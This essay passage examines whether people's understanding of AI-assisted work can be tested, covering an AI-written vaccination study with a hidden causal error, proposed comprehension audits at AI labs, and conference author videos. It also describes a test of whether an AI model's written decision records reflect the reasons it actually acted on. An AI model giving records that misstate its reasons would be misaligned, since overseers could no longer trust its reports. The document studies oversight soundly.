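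The withdrawals also show that somebody has to keep track of how papers depend on each other. One paper in the release is on Hilbert's tenth problem, which concerns whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions. It relies on two other new results from the same release, and if either is wrong, the paper's proof fails too. OpenAI traced the consequences of the sign error within a day, and nobody had to understand all 722 manuscripts to do it.

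When a laboratory releases results before anyone understands them, readers have to do much of the checking that authors would normally do. A theorem with a properly stated Lean proof needs little of that checking. Releasing other results early lets more people look for errors, provided that they know the work is provisional. Having three wrong papers for a day probably did mathematicians little harm. A wrong medical paper can do more, because doctors may change how they treat patients before anyone corrects it.

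### An AI-written study of flu vaccination

Suppose a doctor and a statistician want to know whether flu vaccination prevents heart attacks in people over 65. They have the health records of 200,000 people, about half of whom got vaccinated. This is an observational study, because the researchers observe who got vaccinated instead of deciding it at random. An AI system writes the analysis code, the literature review and the text.

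The system compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people separately among those who caught flu that winter and those who didn't. Statisticians call this controlling for flu. It looks sensible, since flu strongly predicts heart attacks in these invented figures:

| Group | Caught flu | Heart attacks among those with flu | Heart attacks among those without | Heart attacks overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
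| Vaccinated | 5% | 10% | 1% | 1.45% |
| Unvaccinated | 15% | 10% | 1% | 2.35% |

The heart attack rate was 0.9 percentage points lower among vaccinated people than among unvaccinated people. But among people who had flu, vaccinated and unvaccinated people had the same rate, and the same was true among people who did not have flu. The AI system therefore reports that vaccination makes no difference. If the vaccine prevents heart attacks by preventing flu, controlling for flu removes the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

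The code has no bugs, and the arithmetic is right. Controlling for flu might be correct if the infections had come before the vaccinations, since a recent infection could affect both a person's decision to get vaccinated and their heart. The right choice depends on what causes what, which the authors can't determine from the data alone. A good AI reviewer might well raise the problem, but the authors would still have to decide whether the reviewer was right.

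They also have to consider other differences between the groups. If vaccinated people exercise more and the records don't include exercise, part of the 0.9-point difference may be due to exercise rather than the vaccine.

The data exclusions could be just as harmful. Suppose the code drops everyone who had no doctor's appointment in the study's final month, with a comment that their records are incomplete. People who died before that month had none, so the code removes most of the fatal heart attacks from the study.

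| Part | What an author must understand | What people or software can check | What the authors can delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | Which effect they want to measure, in whom and over what period | Whether the analysis matches the written plan | Suggestions for wording |
| Causal assumptions | How the vaccine might work, and how else the groups differ | Whether the records contradict an assumption | A list of possible differences |
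| Data exclusions | Who drops out and why that might matter | Counts of people and deaths before and after each step | Writing the filters |
| Statistical model | What its main estimate means and why each control belongs | Whether reasonable alternatives give similar results | The calculations |
| Code | Where it carries out the decisions above | Whether it finds a known effect in simulated data | Nearly all the writing |
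| Citations | What the most important studies found | Whether each reference exists and its details match | Formatting and a first search |
| Prose | Every important claim and how certain it is | Whether the numbers match the results | Grammar and, where rules allow, a first draft |

The statistician can test the code on simulated patients for whom the vaccine prevents 0.9 heart attacks per 100 people, entirely by preventing flu. The AI system's analysis would find almost no effect, which would expose the mistake. But she would build the simulation this way only if she already knew how the vaccine was supposed to work.

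Authors need to check more than whether each reference exists. A real study may concern people in their thirties when the paper is about another age group, or the literature review may leave out a large trial that found no benefit. Checking the listed references won't reveal the missing trial, so somebody has to know the field or search it independently.

A final round of AI editing can change a paper's claim by changing a single verb. If it replaces "was associated with fewer heart attacks" with "reduced heart attacks", the sentence reads better but makes a causal claim that the study may not support. As with a lawyer's brief, somebody should compare the text before and after the edit.

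Under the ICMJE's rules, the doctor could answer for the causal assumptions and the statistician for the model. But the doctor may not know what it means to control for flu, and the statistician may not have thought about how the vaccine prevents heart attacks. Even if each correctly named the other as responsible for the other's part, they would still miss the mistake. To catch it, they would have to go through the list of controls together and ask how each one relates to the vaccine.

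## Whether understanding can be audited

The doctor and the statistician could both sincerely declare that they understood their vaccination study, and both would be wrong. Such declarations are weak evidence of understanding, because signing one takes the same few seconds whether or not the signer understands the work, and people who don't understand something often don't know it.

How much a signature should change a reader's mind depends on how much more often people sign when they understand:

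odds of understanding after = odds before × P(signs | understands) / P(signs | does not understand)

Suppose 98% of authors who understand their papers would sign, and so would 95% of those who don't. A signature then raises the odds that an author understands the paper by only about 3%. Now suppose 90% of authors who understand their papers would pass an oral examination, but only 30% of the others would. Passing would triple the odds, so a reader who had put the chance that the author understands the paper at 50% would raise it to 75%. These figures are invented, but any test of understanding has to produce a gap like this between the two groups.

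In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known experiments on how people misjudge their own understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes. Later studies found that experts overestimate their understanding in the same way.

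People may overestimate their understanding because they confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it works, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. An engineer who knows that the payment code retries failures may feel that she also knows how it avoids charging a customer twice. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may think they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) concedes that scientists may not be much better than anyone else at this. So even honest signers will often certify that they understand more than they do, although the experiments suggest that trying to explain the work before signing it would help.

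The quality of the work can't replace a test of understanding either. Shintani (2026) argues in *AI to Learn 2.0* that a polished report used to be decent evidence that its author understood the subject, but now may be useful without showing that, a problem he calls "proxy failure." He wants separate evidence that the person can explain the work or apply it to a new case, at least where the work is supposed to show what they have learned.

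### A minimum level of understanding

Before anyone can test understanding, somebody has to decide how much is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least a person must understand for their oversight of an AI system to be more than a formality. They divide it into three abilities, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another:

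- **Verification** means finding unsupported steps and contradictions behind fluent language. The lawyer with the forty-page brief would notice that the decision on page twelve concerned a different sort of contract.
- **Reconstruction** means rebuilding the reasoning without the AI system's summary. If the judge rejected her main precedent, she could work out what was left of the waiver argument.
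- **Boundary awareness** means recognising when to stop. She would realise that the argument depended on emails she hadn't seen, and ask for more time.

Lin and colleagues think oversight tends to collapse abruptly once understanding falls below the threshold. In routine cases, the AI system makes up for what the person has forgotten, so the loss shows only in unusual cases. They also argue that more accurate AI won't solve this, because people get little practice when failures are rare.

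This position paper has no test data and doesn't locate the threshold for any particular job. The abrupt collapse could also be partly an illusion, since understanding might decline steadily while its consequences appear all at once. But an organisation can set a pass mark without finding a point where understanding collapses, just as driving tests have one even though drivers don't suddenly become dangerous one point below it.

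Lin and colleagues insist on testing people without AI assistance, because people must still be able to reason when the assistance is missing or wrong. For example, they suggest having engineers diagnose a planted bug and doctors review patient charts containing deliberate errors.

### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for companies that develop the most advanced AI. Their comprehension audits cover a "contribution", such as a completed experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, however many pull requests and AI agents went into it.

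Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because the work is important or new, or because a warning sign, such as a fall in review comments, suggests that nobody is reading the code. They first study the code, design documents and results without telling the people responsible. If the risk looks low, they can stop there, unless the contribution was chosen at random. They can't fail anyone without a meeting.

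The contributors learn of the audit only when the auditors schedule that meeting, and it must happen before the contributors have time to learn what they don't know. Bodkin and colleagues don't fix a number of days. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the company has to treat the contribution as if it had failed until it does.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors may use an AI assistant to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They also have to say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what they understood when they approved it. Different people can answer different questions. The required depth falls into three tiers:

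| Area | Required depth | Example of a failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and design | Deep understanding | Nobody can justify an important design decision |
| How the software behaves | Deep understanding | Nobody can explain how it fails, or defend the tests |
| Process | Deep understanding | Nobody can explain how the team made a key decision |
| Key findings | Familiarity | Nobody has a reasonable grasp of what the experiments found |
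| Analysis of results | Familiarity | The team gives evasive answers about how it got the results |
| Causes of a model's behaviour | Limited | None, if the answer matches what the field knows |

In a fictional example that Claude drafted and Bodkin and colleagues edited, a team has built software that tries many training settings and automatically passes the best model to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code. Every pull request was reviewed, and all the tests passed. The team lead describes the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the lead says the software leaves it out of the ranking.

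The auditor asks to see where the code handles unfinished runs. A colleague opens it and finds that it fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win on scores it never produced. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, even though it answered the questions about the design well.

In the other example, an engineer got an odd benchmark result, ran the test again and reported only the second. The engineer can list three plausible causes and explain why the team didn't investigate, but can't justify discarding the first result. The team passes with recommendations, because Bodkin and colleagues distinguish between errors of judgement that people can discuss and failures to understand. This distinction gives people less reason to hide mistakes, but it also means a team can pass an audit when its work is wrong.

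Auditors give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing the gaps, or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause all releases that depend on the contribution, including internal ones, until the team shows that it understands the contribution. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Contributors can ask for corrections to a draft report and appeal to a review board. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that an appeal doesn't give the team more time to study.

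Nobody has piloted these audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial at one laboratory, with two full-time auditors, at least 22 audits and no binding consequences. The auditors would grade separately and aim to agree at least 90% of the time. But two auditors can agree because they both mistook the same confident answer for understanding. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the trial found few gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were missing them.

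### How many audits are enough

Suppose that people fail to understand a fraction f of a company's contributions, and that auditors choose contributions at random. One audit finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − f, so n audits all find nothing wrong with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. To make this chance at least d, auditors need

n ≥ ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

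If the failure rate f is 10%, the company needs 22 audits for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure (ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 ≈ 21.9), which is why the proposed trial has 22. For the same chance, it needs nine audits if f is 25% and 230 if f is 1%.

The formula only works for failures that auditors recognise. If they miss half of them, f falls from 10% to an effective 5%, and the company needs 45 audits instead of 22. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Ten audits of one badly run team reveal much less about a company than ten audits spread across it.

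Auditors can also wrongly fail contributions that people do understand. If they do so 2% of the time, a company with no real failures would still fail at least one of 22 audits 36% of the time (1 − 0.98²² ≈ 0.36). Each failure pauses a release, so the appeal process matters.

A clean record calls for the same caution. If the true failure rate were 10%, all 22 audits would still come up clean about one time in ten. And a judge who learned that a law firm had passed 22 random audits would know something about the firm, but little about whether the lawyer in the case at hand understood the brief.

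### A conference that asks authors to explain their papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is already trying a simpler approach on every submission. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its organisers write that AI tools let people produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problems. They worry about talks by speakers who can't answer basic questions.

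Every paper for STOC 2027 therefore needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the results, the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, but a human author must present it and be visible on screen. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk "with no consideration of the technical merits".

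Huiberts (2026) recalls in *The STOC Video* that STOC began asking for videos in 2020 because of the pandemic, and she spends about half a week making hers. Those earlier videos were talks for an audience, while the new ones are private and needn't be polished, because their main purpose is to provide evidence about the author.

STOC had listed 1,665 submissions before the video deadline of 16 November, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes per video, watching each one once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 programme committee members. That is much less time than an audit would take, and reviewers can focus on suspicious papers.

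It is too early to know how well the videos work. Authors will learn STOC's decisions on 1 February 2027, according to its *Call for Papers*. The organisers describe the new policies as experiments. They could learn more from the video policy by recording reviewers' opinions of each video and comparing them with how the same authors handle questions at the conference in June.

The main weakness of the videos is that viewers can't interrupt. An author has two weeks between the paper deadline and the video deadline, and could spend them rehearsing an explanation that an AI system wrote. The team lead in the fictional audit would have made an excellent video. A bad video is therefore stronger evidence than a good one, because an author who can't explain the main idea after two weeks, with AI-made slides, probably doesn't understand it. Even a bad video is evidence only about the author who speaks.

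Job interviews allow follow-up questions. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) reports that a group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, describes European hiring committees that already ask for three papers so that nobody simply counts publications. Three papers are few enough to discuss properly. But if candidates choose them, they will choose the ones they know best, so the committee won't learn how well they understand the work they usually sign.

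### Other ways to test understanding

An employer could also test people during ordinary work. A colleague could write a quiz like Litt's. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that quizzes can detect differences in understanding.

Planted errors test the ability to recognise when work is wrong. Someone could move the line that creates the payment key back inside the loop and see whether the engineer objects. Noticing the change shows some vigilance, but she shows understanding if she can explain that a lost reply would now lead to a second charge. This is why Lin and colleagues ask engineers to diagnose planted bugs. The person running the test needs a reliable way to remove the error afterwards, because a law firm that forgot about a fake precedent it had planted could end up citing it in court.

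Bodkin and colleagues suggest using records of how people work with AI agents as warning signs, including how long they inspect the output and how often they probe it. These records are better evidence that someone didn't understand the work than that they did, since nobody can understand a new 600-line change in ten seconds.

Lumbroso has designed a reconstruction test for written records of decisions. His example is a record about phone-app logins, which includes a security requirement that would change the recommendation. A reader who took no part in the decision sees only the record and predicts what would happen if that requirement applied. The reader should predict a switch to another method. As a control, the reader also considers a change to the app's colour scheme, which shouldn't affect the recommendation.

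The tester then gives the same version of the AI model the original instructions, with and without each change, but not the record. If the choice stays the same when the record implies it should change, the stated reason may not have affected the choice. If the new colour scheme changes the choice, the model may have relied on a reason it left out of the record. Missing context or erratic behaviour could explain either result, so Lumbroso treats a mismatch as grounds for investigation, not proof of a bad record.

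He hasn't run the test yet, though he has more than a thousand records from about 70 projects to try it on. It is designed to examine a record, but a signer could make the predictions instead, without seeing the record. The lawyer, for example, would have to say whether her brief should still lead with waiver if the buyer had objected in February. This would test something close to the ability to say what would change a piece of work.

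American nuclear operators must pass a written examination and an operating test to be licensed to run a reactor's controls. Bodkin and colleagues cite the regulator's examination standards as a precedent for their audit reports, but they point out that such regimes cover engineered systems whose principles people understand well. A reactor operator's examiners know the right answers in advance, whereas auditors of AI research often have to work them out. A licence also certifies a person and not a particular piece of work, so the professional examination the lawyer passed years ago doesn't show that she understood the brief she signed at five.

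| Method | What a good result can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed declaration | The signer accepts responsibility | Whether she understands any of the work |
| Review-time log | She had time to read it | Whether she learned anything |
| Quiz before merging | She can answer those questions | Whatever the questions left out |
| Planted errors | She catches errors of that kind | Other errors, and whether she can explain the work |
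| Reconstruction test | The record predicts the AI system's choices | Whether any person understands them |
| Recorded talk | One author can present the main ideas | Unexpected questions, and the other authors |
| Comprehension audit | The team can explain the work under questioning | Whether the work is correct, and all the work nobody audited |
| Licensing examination | The person is competent to do the job | Whether she understood this deliverable |

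No organisation needs all of these. Zhu and colleagues recommend evidence that fits why someone needs to understand the work. An engineer who has to stop faulty payments should be tested with planted errors, while a lawyer who has to answer a judge should be tested with questions.

### Cramming, coaching and confident answers

Universities and medicine have long used oral examinations, but the results are not entirely reliable. Examiners can disagree about the same answer, and a candidate who handles one case well may handle the next one badly, so the result of a short examination depends partly on which questions come up. An auditor who has 90 minutes to question someone about a large software project will have the same problem.

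The experiments with students and developers give some reason to think understanding can be audited. Balepur and colleagues, for example, used questions to find gaps in understanding among students whose games worked. But those researchers used fixed questions with known answers, while an auditor has to invent follow-up questions on the spot and judge the replies.

A company could test its auditors by giving them a mix of real contributors and impostors, such as engineers from another team who had studied the project for two days. The auditors wouldn't be told who was who. If they passed 90% of the contributors and 30% of the impostors, the company could use those rates in the formula for the odds. If they passed both groups equally often, passing an audit would be no better evidence of understanding than a signature.

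Impostors of this kind are also a good model of people who cram for an audit. Short notice makes cramming harder, but how short it must be depends on the work. The lawyer could have mastered her brief in two days, so an audit with a week's notice would not show what she knew when she signed. People who cram may also overestimate what they have learned. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners are particularly prone to this after someone has explained something to them, so a team that spends the night before an audit with an AI tutor may sincerely believe it understands the work.

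Whether cramming defeats the purpose depends on what the recipient needs. If a judge wants an explanation, it hardly matters whether the lawyer learned the argument before or after filing. But if her understanding was supposed to catch errors before she filed, learning it afterward is too late. Bodkin and colleagues care mainly about errors, so they look for dated design notes and other records from the time of the work, and they don't count rehearsed answers as evidence of understanding. An AI system could write convincing design notes too, so follow-up questions are the best protection against cramming and coaching.

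Auditors may still miss more gaps in a fluent speaker's understanding than in a hesitant one's. Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to allow for anxiety, disability and limited English, and to repeat each answer in their own words to check that they have understood it. But if an engineer gives a vague answer and the auditor restates it clearly, the engineer can agree without understanding it. Asking the engineer to apply the answer to a new case would be safer. STOC's reviewers can make the opposite mistake by rejecting a correct and important paper because its author is bad at giving talks, even though the author may understand it perfectly.

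### Cost, independence and blame

The proposed trial would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, or about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, excluding the initial training. A company that spends billions on training models can easily afford this, and fixing the number of audits avoids a worry behind the 1941 *Morgan* ruling, that officials would be forever testifying about old decisions. An audit this long would be absurd for a routine brief, but a colleague could read the lawyer's waiver argument in half an hour and question her about it for ten minutes, without any AI system in the room. Bodkin and colleagues think versions for other organisations would need less specialised expertise, though they haven't designed any.

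Keeping auditors independent is harder. An outside firm may depend on a laboratory for income or for continued access to its models, and there are so few leading laboratories that losing one client could ruin the firm. An internal auditor may have a manager who wants to release a product soon. The strongest protection Bodkin and colleagues propose is a legal requirement for external audits by an auditor the laboratory can't choose. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing what the staff understand.

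Audits could also create scapegoats, the problem Elish described with her crumple zones. Bodkin and colleagues want companies to keep the results out of performance reviews and disciplinary decisions, to protect contributors from retaliation, and to make an executive responsible for fixing a failure. These rules are sensible but may be hard to enforce. If a junior engineer's poor answer delays a major release by a month, her colleagues will remember it even if it stays out of her performance review.

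Lin and colleagues go further and argue that nobody should bear formal responsibility for work that their job doesn't let them verify. If an engineer approves 200 changes a day and fails an audit, her employer has mostly learned that the job is impossible. They would have the employer change how she works with the AI system, add a second reviewer, limit what she has to approve, or move the responsibility to people who can carry it.
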